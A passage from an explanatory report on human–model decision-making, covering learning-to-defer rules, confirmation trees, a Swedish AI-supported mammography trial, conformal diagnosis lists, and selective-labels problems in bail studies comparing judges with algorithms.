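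Close pairs also become harder to find as the number of measurements grows. In Alur and colleagues' analysis, the distance between paired cases shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of cases and *d* is the number of measurements. With nine measurements, halving the distance takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many cases. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, so pairing similar images pixel by pixel would take far more images than anyone could collect.

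If no available model's predictions can change much between nearby patients, then a tight cluster of patients is an indistinguishable group. Alur and colleagues calculate that a tolerance of 0.01 is guaranteed if no model's predictions vary by more than four percentage points within the group. Pairing neighbours therefore assumes that the relevant models are smooth on the chosen scale. Boosting replaces that assumption with an explicit class of models and uses the outcomes to find which differences between patients matter.

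### When the decision changes the outcome

Both the swap test and the learned groups assume that admitting a patient doesn't affect whether the hospital records an adverse outcome. In the emergency-room study it might, because urgent treatment counts as an adverse outcome and only an admitted patient can have it on that visit. Suppose two patients have the same bleed, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the first is treated and the second stops bleeding without treatment, the hospital records an adverse outcome only for the first, and the doctor seems to have been right about both. The records also miss patients who were sent home and later went to a hospital outside the network.

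Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on urgent treatment after admission, so the emergency doctor does not make their own prediction come true just by admitting a patient. They also counted patients who returned to the same hospital network, the largest in the region. These points reduce the concern, which is a form of the selective-labels problem, but admission itself may still account for some of the 42 harmful swaps.

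The difficulty is greater when the decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the swap test to college advisers, who can offer students extra help. If students with identical records have different outcomes depending on whether an adviser helped them, the adviser may have known something that was not in the record, the help may have worked, or both, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. It can also miss real expertise. Suppose an adviser correctly picks out the students who are about to drop out, and the help lowers their risk to that of everyone else. The adviser's choices will then have no relation to who drops out.

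### Two valid groupings with opposite answers

The same patients and model class may have several multicalibrated partitions, and Alur and colleagues don't say how to choose between them. The choice can matter a great deal. One example is the earlier case of the 40 patients, who bleed when exactly one of two signs is present, with all linear scores as the model class.

- One valid partition is a single group of all 40 patients. Within it, the judgement of a doctor who has learned the pattern appears extremely valuable.
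- Another valid partition puts the 20 patients with exactly one sign in one group and the other 20 in a second group. Everyone in the first group bleeds and nobody in the second does. No model has any covariance with the outcome inside either group, but neither does the doctor, whose judgement now appears worthless.

Even with the same doctor, patients and models, whether the doctor adds anything "within indistinguishable groups" depends partly on which groups the hospital uses. The starting predictions, the width of the rounding scale and the minimum group size can affect which groups the boosting procedure finds.

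One reasonable way to choose between partitions is to compare their predictions on new patients. If one partition gives 200 people a 10% risk and another gives the same people 30%, at least one figure must be wrong, and the hospital can test both by counting how many of those people bleed. In this example, using a single group gives everyone a 50% risk, with a squared error of 0.25, while using two groups gives each person a risk of 0% or 100% and is always right. The hospital should prefer the two groups and conclude that a better formula could replace this doctor. Choosing the partition in which doctors look best would lead to the opposite conclusion, and with real data it would also favour groups where the doctors had been lucky.

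This comparison works only when the partitions group enough patients differently. It cannot show which group was right for patient 1, because he was the only person with his combination of score and painkillers.

### When the patients change

The guarantees also assume that future patients come from the same population as past ones. A group can stop being indistinguishable even if the risk for every kind of patient stays the same. In the single group of 40, ten patients had neither sign, ten had only sign A, ten had only sign B and ten had both. Suppose the next 40 include 20 with neither sign, ten with only A, ten with only B and none with both. Half of them still bleed, so the hospital would see no change in the group's average. But now everyone with sign A bleeds, compared with a third of those without it. A hospital that keeps using the old group will credit the doctor for detecting a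 difference that a simple score could now detect.

Changes in the records can have the same effect. If a hospital began to record whether patients take blood thinners and added this to its models' inputs, the models could use some of the information the doctors had been contributing. The hospital would then need to regroup its cases and estimate the value of the doctors' judgement again.

The emergency-room study could not detect such changes, because its random split put patients from all five years in both the training and test data. Forming the groups on patients from 2014 to 2017 and testing them on those from 2018 would show how well the groups last over one year.

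### When doctors follow only some of the advice

Grouping similar cases is also harder when doctors follow a model's predictions selectively. Alur and colleagues' guarantee for this situation (Theorem 6.1) requires groups in which the outcome is at most slightly related to the models, the doctors' habits of following advice, and every combination of a model with a habit. Including the combinations makes the model class much richer. If both the models and the habits are trees up to three levels deep, a combination of the two can be a tree six levels deep, with up to 63 questions. A hospital with barely enough data to form groups for the models alone will not have enough for the combinations.

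The theorem also covers only habits that depend on recorded data, such as ignoring the score for everyone over 65, so it does not cover a doctor who overrides the model because a patient looks grey. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients in a group bleed, so the model gives everyone a 20% risk. Twenty of the patients look grey, and 12 of those bleed. The doctor makes their own decision for the grey patients and relies on the model for the other 80. Only eight of those 80 bleed, so the model's 20% is twice their true rate.

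Regrouping the data can't correct this, because nobody recorded which patients looked grey. The model could adjust only if the doctor recorded an impression of each patient before seeing the prediction.

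## Who judges first and who settles disagreements

The same doctor and model can produce different decisions depending on what each sees, who answers first and who makes the final choice. Suppose again that the doctor would admit patient 1 and the model would send him home. Hospitals can organize the work in at least six ways.

| Arrangement | What the doctor sees | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
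| Advice first | the patient and the model's answer together | the doctor |
| Advice second | the patient, then the model's answer | the doctor, who has already given an answer |
| Deferral | the patient, if a rule hands him over | nobody, because only one side decides |
| Tie-breaker | the patient only | a second doctor |
| Routing | the patient and the model's score, which also sets the number of doctors | the doctors |
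| Joint list | the patient only | a formula that edits the doctor's list of diagnoses |

### Deferral

A hospital that uses deferral needs a rule for choosing which cases the doctor decides. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) explain that handing over the cases the model is least certain about can be a mistake, because the doctor may do even worse on them. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They prove that a designer can ignore the expert's strengths and weaknesses if the expert does equally well on every case, which is rarely true of doctors.

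Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule for deferring to an expert that leads to the fewest mistakes. A case goes to the expert when, given the record, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most likely answer. Suppose a patient's record implies a 70% risk of bleeding, so predicting a bleed would be right 70% of the time. If doctors are right for 80% of patients with similar records, a doctor should decide. If the doctor's time also matters, the 10-point gain in accuracy has to be worth that time. The doctors may do better because they see things missing from the record, such as grey skin, but applying the rule takes only an estimate of how often they are right about patients with similar records.

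Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the rule together by treating "hand over" as an extra answer. For each patient, the program divides 100% among "bleed", "no bleed" and "hand over", and the largest share determines what happens. Training minimizes the average of

−log(share given to the true outcome) − log(share given to "hand over")

where the second term counts only if the doctor was right about that patient. For patients with a 70% risk and doctors who are right 80% of the time, the best shares are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8. That gives 39% to "bleed", 17% to "no bleed" and 44% to "hand over", so the doctor decides, as the rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this works in general, provided the program is flexible enough and has enough data.

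Joint training matters most when the model is simple. In another of their examples, the cases form two groups. A straight line can separate ill from healthy in the smaller group, but only the expert can do so in the larger one. A straight-line model trained alone on all the cases does badly on both groups because one line has to fit both. When the model and the rule are trained together, the model fits the smaller group and the rule sends the larger one to the expert.

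*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compared training a model together with its rule for consulting an expert with training the model first and adding the rule afterwards. The two tasks were sorting galaxies by shape and detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. For galaxies, joint training lowered the combined loss by an average of 39% with the simplest model and about 9% with larger ones. For cancer, the reduction was 4.5% with the simplest model and almost zero with the largest, although the largest gained 1.7% when one kind of error was weighted more heavily than the other. A hospital with a capable model may therefore gain more from choosing the right cases to hand to an expert than from retraining the model.

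### Sharing out a doctor's time

Wilder and colleagues account for the expert's time by applying a penalty to each consultation. A hospital with a fixed number of doctors can instead refer the patients for whom a doctor makes the most difference, until the doctors have no time left.

Suppose 100 patients arrive, and the hospital counts a missed bleed as 9 units of harm and a needless admission as 1. Going by the model, the hospital sends home only the patients with a 2.5% risk, because the others are at or above the 10% threshold that these weights imply.

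| Risk | Patients | Bleeds | Harm if the model decides | Harm if the doctor decides | Harm avoided per patient by asking the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | 1 | 9 (one miss) | 5 (five needless admissions) | 0.1 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 (18 needless admissions) | 8 (eight needless admissions) | 0.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 (ten needless admissions) | 14 (one miss, five needless admissions) | −0.2 |
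| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 (two needless admissions) | 2 (two needless admissions) | 0 |

The model alone causes 39 units of harm, and the doctor alone causes 29. With unlimited time, the doctor should see the 60 patients in the two lowest-risk groups, which lowers the total harm to 25.

If the doctor has time for only 20 patients, those should be the patients at 10%. The total is then 29, the same as if the doctor had seen all 100. If the doctor instead saw the 20 patients at 50%, about whom the model is least certain, the total would be 43. Adding a penalty of 0.3 units for each patient the doctor sees would have the same effect as the limit of 20, because only the patients at 10% lower the total by more than 0.3 each when the doctor sees them.

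The doctor's performance may also change during the week. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a deferral rule that allows for this. In tests on chest X-rays with a radiologist whose accuracy drifted over a working week, the rule gave the model fewer cases while the radiologist was accurate and more as they tired. An ordinary rule handed over cases at an almost constant rate.

### What clinicians do when the system withholds a prediction

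Most tests of deferral use decisions that people made without AI and assume that people would decide the same way when a model hands them a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. Each condition has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions about each patient, one for each condition.

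Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The screen showed 125 clinicians the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other 134, it hid the predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative.

The main analysis covers the conditions for which the AI's prediction was likely to be wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of this loss. But undertreatment, or failing to treat a condition that needed it, was significantly more common when the system withheld its prediction than when clinicians worked without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never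 used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

Perhaps some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the instructions. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't work out the effect of deferral from how its doctors performed before it had the system. The test also favored deferral. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong one, and only about 11% of those it withheld were right. A system in real use would show some wrong predictions and withhold more right ones.

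### A second person as tie-breaker

In a **hybrid confirmation tree**, a person and a model judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the model's answer.

A second doctor who also noticed patient 1's grey skin would probably admit him. The tree would still admit patients 9 and 10 needlessly, because the first doctor and the model agree about them, so no second doctor sees them.

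Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the model, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the model is right and the second person agrees. If *h* and *m* are both 80%, the tree is 89.6% accurate and uses an average of 1.32 people per case. A majority vote of three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, is equally accurate but uses an average of 2.32 people per case.

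The formula implies that the tree is more accurate than a single person whenever the model is right more than half the time. It is more accurate than the model whenever (*h*/(1 − *h*))² is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). People who are right 80% of the time can therefore improve on any model that is less than 94% accurate. For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%.

These limits change if errors are correlated. A second doctor who tends to make the same mistakes as the first will confirm them and reject the model's corrections. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated that when people's answers correlate strongly with each other and with the model's, the tree can't beat both the model and a three-person vote. They also simulated the tree with existing answers from six data sets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasting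 and criminal rearrest. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

### The tie-breaker compared with advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual practice of showing people the model's answer. They reanalysed ten data sets containing about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people. Four of the sets involved medical images, and the others covered deepfakes, news headlines, rearrest, and beer, book and hotel reviews. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided for each pair.

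The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Two of the data sets come from the colorectal study, in which endoscopists with advice outperformed both endoscopists without it and the tool alone. The tree was still more accurate there, by about two points for experts and one point for less experienced endoscopists, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

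The advantage came from how each method settled disagreements. In the table, the last two columns show how often the final answer was right.

| | Cases per 100 | Person with advice | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, first person wrong | 21 | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong, first person right | 13 | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly kept their own answers, whether right or wrong. The tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, rejected good advice less often. They were also worse at catching the model's errors, because the cases that misled the model often misled them too. Of the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, people with advice settled about 17 correctly and the tie-breakers about 21.

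However, always following the model would also have settled 21 correctly. On these averages, the tree was better than advice but no better than the model alone. Results differed between the data sets, and a hospital may still want a person to approve every decision. But the evidence best supports using the tree to keep people in charge without losing much of a good model's accuracy, rather than as a reliable way to achieve complementarity.

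The comparison also favours the tree because the tree uses more people. A fairer test would give the advice group a second person in the same share of cases. Nobody in these studies acted as a tie-breaker, so the results don't show how people would judge a case if they knew that a colleague and a model had disagreed about it.

The choice of tie-breaker has a large effect on accuracy. Berger and colleagues used the data sets in which the same people worked with and without advice, and divided those people into thirds by unaided accuracy. People in the lowest third did 17 points better in the tree than with advice when someone from the top third broke ties, but one point worse when the tie-breaker was also from the lowest third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and call on a senior doctor only to settle disagreements.

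The model's threshold determines which decisions get a second opinion. At a 10% threshold, the model recommends admitting all ten patients in the original example, so it disagrees with the doctor only when the doctor wants to send someone home. A second doctor then reviews the case, and the patient goes home only if both doctors agree.

### Settling disagreements by confidence

A pair can also settle disagreements without a third person, by following whichever member is more likely to be right given their stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that the more accurate model isn't always the better partner for this, because **metacognitive sensitivity**, the degree to which a judge is more confident when right than when wrong, also matters. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer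 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and equally confident about every case. By Li and Steyvers' formula, a model that is 80% accurate with a sensitivity of 60% raises the pair's accuracy to about 82%. A model that is 75% accurate with a sensitivity of 85% raises it to about 87%, because its confidence shows more clearly when to use its answer.

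They tested the formula on 4,000 pairings of people and models that had classified distorted photographs. Its predictions correlated with the pairs' actual accuracy at 0.92. The formula assumes that the model's confidence is unrelated to whether the person is right. Without an assumption like this, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's no-free-lunch theorem applies.

### Routing in breast screening

The largest controlled test of a working arrangement between people and a model is a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination.

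In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. That would mean about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The measured reduction was 44.2%, as Sánchez (2026) reports in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

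| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found, and the difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). The rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower in the AI group, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was mainly designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

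The rise in sensitivity calls for cautious interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number found between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been found before the next screening, that number would have fallen by about 1.4 too. So most of them would probably have come to light later, or never. Finding a cancer years earlier may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms exposes her to needless treatment. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, some of which would never spread.

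The trial shows that one radiologist with this software can usually replace two without it. The software both set the number of readers and advised them, and the trial doesn't separate the effects of these two roles. The trial also doesn't test complementarity, because no group was assessed by the software alone.

A smaller Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' judgements independent of the software. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the software alone found 2% fewer. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, and both arrangements met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The trial also tested two radiologists plus the software. In that arrangement, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer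 screening*, an examination that the software scored above a set level went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This resembles a confirmation tree in which several people settle the disagreement together, and it did better than two radiologists alone.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

When a doctor makes the final decision with a model's advice, the hospital can still choose whether the doctor or the model answers first. A doctor who sees the model's answer first may fixate on it and stop looking, while a doctor who answers first may refuse to change an answer they have already recorded.

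Doctors can gain very little from a model that performs much better than they do. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The trial only compared access with no access, so it doesn't show whether changing who judged first would have helped. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one would not help doctors who disregard its answers.

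In the data sets from *Beyond AI advice*, the model was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements and the person in the other 13. Making people answer first might lead them to accept less advice, both right and wrong. Accuracy would then rise only if acceptance of wrong advice fell by more than 1.6 times as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice (21/13 ≈ 1.6). This may be easy to achieve if people tend to accept too much advice. But the people in these data sets already rejected about two-thirds of the right advice, so making them more committed to their own answers would probably have lowered accuracy.

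The colorectal study is weak evidence that the time between the two answers matters. Its endoscopists judged every video clip without advice, then judged it again at least two weeks later with the tool's answer on the screen. They gave up their wrong answers far more readily than the clinicians in the four studies where working with AI fell short of the AI alone, perhaps because they were not defending an answer they had just given. But part of the difference must come from the ordinary inconsistency of judging the same clip twice, and the study also differed from the other four in its task and in using a real tool.

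Explanations have not reliably solved the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments found no significant benefit from them, and the newer data that Berger and colleagues analysed are consistent with that finding. In one of their data sets, dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions first on their own, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation added. The explanation made them no more accurate than they were with only the AI's diagnosis. Across 16 conditions with explanations or other added information, the confirmation tree was more accurate than advice in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three.

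All three exceptions came from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is barely better than chance adds little. In the same experiment, telling people how accurate the AI was raised their accuracy by about 13 points compared with showing its answer alone, more than any of the explanations did. That makes sense, because these people should have followed the AI almost every time. The same information would not help experts who are as good as the model choose which answers to accept.

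Training in how to use AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors with such training.

### Lists of possible answers

Many disagreements arise because each side has to name a single answer. A doctor unsure between two diagnoses could instead list both. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the person makes such a list and a model then removes unlikely answers and adds likely ones the person missed.

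The final list must keep the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε if it was on the person's list, and add it with probability at least 1 − δ if it was missing. Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists that meet both requirements come from two thresholds, one for keeping an answer and the other for adding one.

Suppose the doctor thinks patient 1 has either an ulcer or an inflamed stomach lining. The model gives 55% to an ulcer, 25% to swollen veins in the gullet, 12% to cancer, 3% to inflammation and 5% to everything else. If the threshold is 5% for keeping one of the doctor's answers and 20% for adding a new one, the final list contains the ulcer and the swollen veins.

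The hospital sets the thresholds using past cases. With ε = 5%, it takes the cases in which the right diagnosis was on the doctor's list and chooses a threshold that would have kept it in about 95% of them. With δ = 30%, it takes the cases in which the doctor had missed the right diagnosis and chooses a threshold that would have added it in about 70%. If the doctor's own lists contain the right diagnosis 85% of the time, the final lists contain it at least

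0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 ≈ 91%

of the time. The editing wrongly removes the right diagnosis in up to 4% of cases but adds it in at least 10%. These guarantees hold however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce long lists.

The guarantees assume that new cases resemble past ones and that doctors keep making their lists in the same way. Doctors who learn what the model is good at might leave those diagnoses off their lists, or write longer lists to be safe. Noorani and colleagues therefore provide a version that adjusts the thresholds after every case. The threshold for keeping a diagnosis becomes slightly more lenient if the final list dropped the correct diagnosis, and slightly stricter if the list kept it.

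Noorani and colleagues tested their method on images, numerical estimates and written medical cases. With suitable settings, the lists that people and models made together contained the right answer more often than the lists either made alone, were shorter, or both. The tests scored only the lists, and a doctor would still have to decide how to treat a patient with two diagnoses on the list. The paper cites earlier experiments by Babbar and others in which showing people an AI's list of possible answers improved their accuracy.

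### When to show, withhold or automate

For each kind of prediction, a hospital can let the model decide, show the model's prediction to a doctor, or have the doctor decide without seeing it. The best option is the one with the lowest expected harm, counting the doctor's time as part of that harm.

Across the ten data sets in *Beyond AI advice*, when the model was right, people were right about 73% of the time alone and 78% with advice. When the model was wrong, they were right about 57% of the time alone and 51% with advice. If these rates applied to every prediction, people's accuracy would depend on how likely the model was to be right.

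| Chance that the model is right | Withhold advice | Show advice | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| 60% | 66% | 67% | 60% |
| 70% | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 69% | 73% | 80% |

Showing advice is slightly better than withholding it whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, and automation is best when the model's chance of being right is above about 70%. Both thresholds are rough. Cases that are easy for a model are often easy for people too, so people would probably do better than the table suggests where the model is confident, which would raise the threshold for automation.

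In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing radiologists an AI's prediction was rarely the best option. A hospital therefore needs its own data on how its doctors decide with and without the AI's prediction.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained a program to choose among the three options: the AI alone, the reader alone, or the reader with the AI's prediction. They used a public set of radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI predictions, and pooled the readings of each image into those of a single composite reader. That reader was 91.9% accurate alone and 92.3% accurate with the AI's predictions, while the AI alone was 92.0% accurate. A program that could choose only between the AI and the unaided reader reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. With all three options, the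 best program reached 97.5% and passed 38% of cases to the reader.

The second result is hard to believe. The program did just as well when given only the name of the finding, such as a fracture, without the image or the AI's prediction. It could then only assign each of the 14 findings to one of the three options. For that to raise accuracy from 92% to 97.5%, the reader with AI would have to do very well on findings where both the AI and the unaided reader did badly, and badly on findings where at least one of them did well. Advice is unlikely to have that effect, so an error in the data or the scoring seems more likely. Sun and colleagues found similar gains on two larger sets of X-rays, but they simulated the effect of the AI's advice in those tests.

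A better test would randomly assign cases to the three options and record what doctors actually decide. The doctors who don't see a prediction should know that the system has withheld it, because in Jabbour and colleagues' study that knowledge alone changed which patients doctors treated.

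## Human override in courts, child protection and clinics

Courts, child protection agencies and hospitals usually let a person override the model. It is hard to tell whether this improves decisions, because a decision often prevents anyone from seeing the outcome that would show whether it was right. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

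### Selective labels

Researchers call this the problem of **selective labels**. They see outcomes for only some cases because an earlier decision hid the rest. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each assess the same 100 defendants and each would release 80, but only the judge's decisions take effect. Misconduct means that a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested for a new offence.

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct |
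|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 8 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 4 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | unknown |
| Neither | 10 | unknown |

Of the 80 defendants the judge released, 12 (15%) committed misconduct. The algorithm's rate depends on the ten people whom only the algorithm would have released. It would be 10% if none of them had committed misconduct and 22.5% if all of them had.

Scoring the algorithm only on the 70 defendants with known outcomes could make it look better than it is, because the judge may have detained the other ten for a good reason missing from the algorithm's data, such as a threat to a witness. The algorithm's rate for the 70 is 11%, which looks better than the judge's.

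*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm. Without any assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Randomizing the advice

Researchers can get round the problem by showing judges the algorithm's advice in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. At a first hearing, a judge in the county either releases the defendant on a signature or requires cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and decided without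 it in 943.

The judge can err by releasing someone on a signature who then commits misconduct, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed none if released. Only the first kind of mistake can be observed. But because assignment was random, both groups contain about the same share of people who would commit misconduct if released, so researchers can still compare the total number of mistakes.

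For every 100 defendants, let *q* be the number who would commit misconduct if released on a signature, *r* the number who are released and do so, and *b* the number who have to post cash bail. The people who would have committed misconduct but had to post bail number *q* − *r*, so the needless bail decisions number *b* − (*q* − *r*). Adding the *r* mistaken releases gives

mistakes = 2*r* + *b* − *q*

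Nobody knows *q*, but it is the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, 12 are released and commit misconduct and 25 have to post bail when the judge doesn't see the score, compared with 10 and 26 when the judge does. The score has then prevented 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 mistakes per 100 defendants, although the total number of mistakes in each group is still unknown. This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them the score.

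In Dane County, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had. About 25% of defendants had to post cash bail either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes, whether they counted missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. They present these interim results, which come from one judge in one county, mainly to illustrate their method.

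They also estimated how the score would have done by itself. No defendant's case was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range. The score alone would have required needless cash bail much more often than the judge did. When the outcome measured was a new violent offence, it would also have made significantly more mistakes overall.

In the cases decided without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and required bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. Only about 5% of defendants in the study were arrested for a new violent offence, so nearly all of the 195 releases were right by that measure. Even if the judge was wrong to require bail from all 89, the score would have made more mistakes than the judge unless at least 53 of the 195 had gone on to commit a violent offence.

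This comparison partly tests how strict the score is. The score recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, so it was bound to do badly when almost nobody committed the offence in question and each needless bail counted as much as a violent crime. But Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied the weights, from counting a violent crime as 100 times worse than a needless bail to the reverse, and the score never did clearly better. At many ratios, the data were too uncertain to show which side did better.

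### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so the lenient judges' cases show what happens to people whom a stricter judge would have detained. If one judge released everybody, researchers could observe the misconduct rate among all the defendants the algorithm would release. No judge does, so Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share that judge released, and extended the line to a 100% release rate.

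The study used 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. To avoid confusing skill with strictness, the researchers compared the misconduct rate under each judge with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants.

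By this measure, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had randomly picked the same number of people to release, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

The extended line implies that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which implies that about 9% of the people they detained would have done so. This estimate is rough, and any rate up to about 20% would fit the data. But if the judges had been good at picking out dangerous defendants, the rate among the people they detained should have been well above 15.9%.

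The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (correlation 0.64 after allowing for chance), so this was not just luck.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to see what set the better ones apart. They called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise, so even a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse could count as high-skill. As a group, however, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

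The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often and for defendants with similar risk scores and criminal records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a background as a prosecutor made no significant difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group. The main difference was in how judges used side information:

- Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact says much about risk. They gave less weight to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct.
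- They relied more on cash bail, without information about what the defendant could afford. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
- After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges released 5.6 points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them over the next four shifts. High-skill judges hardly changed.

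These are correlations, and sorting judges by their results makes the groups look more different than they are. But they suggest that most of these judges too often thought they had found what Meehl called a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the model's prediction.

Judges in this setting also had little chance to learn anything decisive. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants, or properly heard from their lawyers, might have had better reasons to override.

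The two bail studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict, even though the score did worse than the judge in Dane County and the algorithm did better than most judges in the other city. The Dane County study tested the recommendations as issued, including how strict they were, while the other study held strictness constant and tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. A score can rank people well and still recommend detaining too many of them. In that case, a court should change the threshold before it gives judges more or less freedom to override.

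Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably tell how well any particular judge performed, so a court could not use their data to reserve overrides for its best judges.

Neither study suggests that giving a judge a score changes much by itself. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

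### A faulty score in Allegheny County

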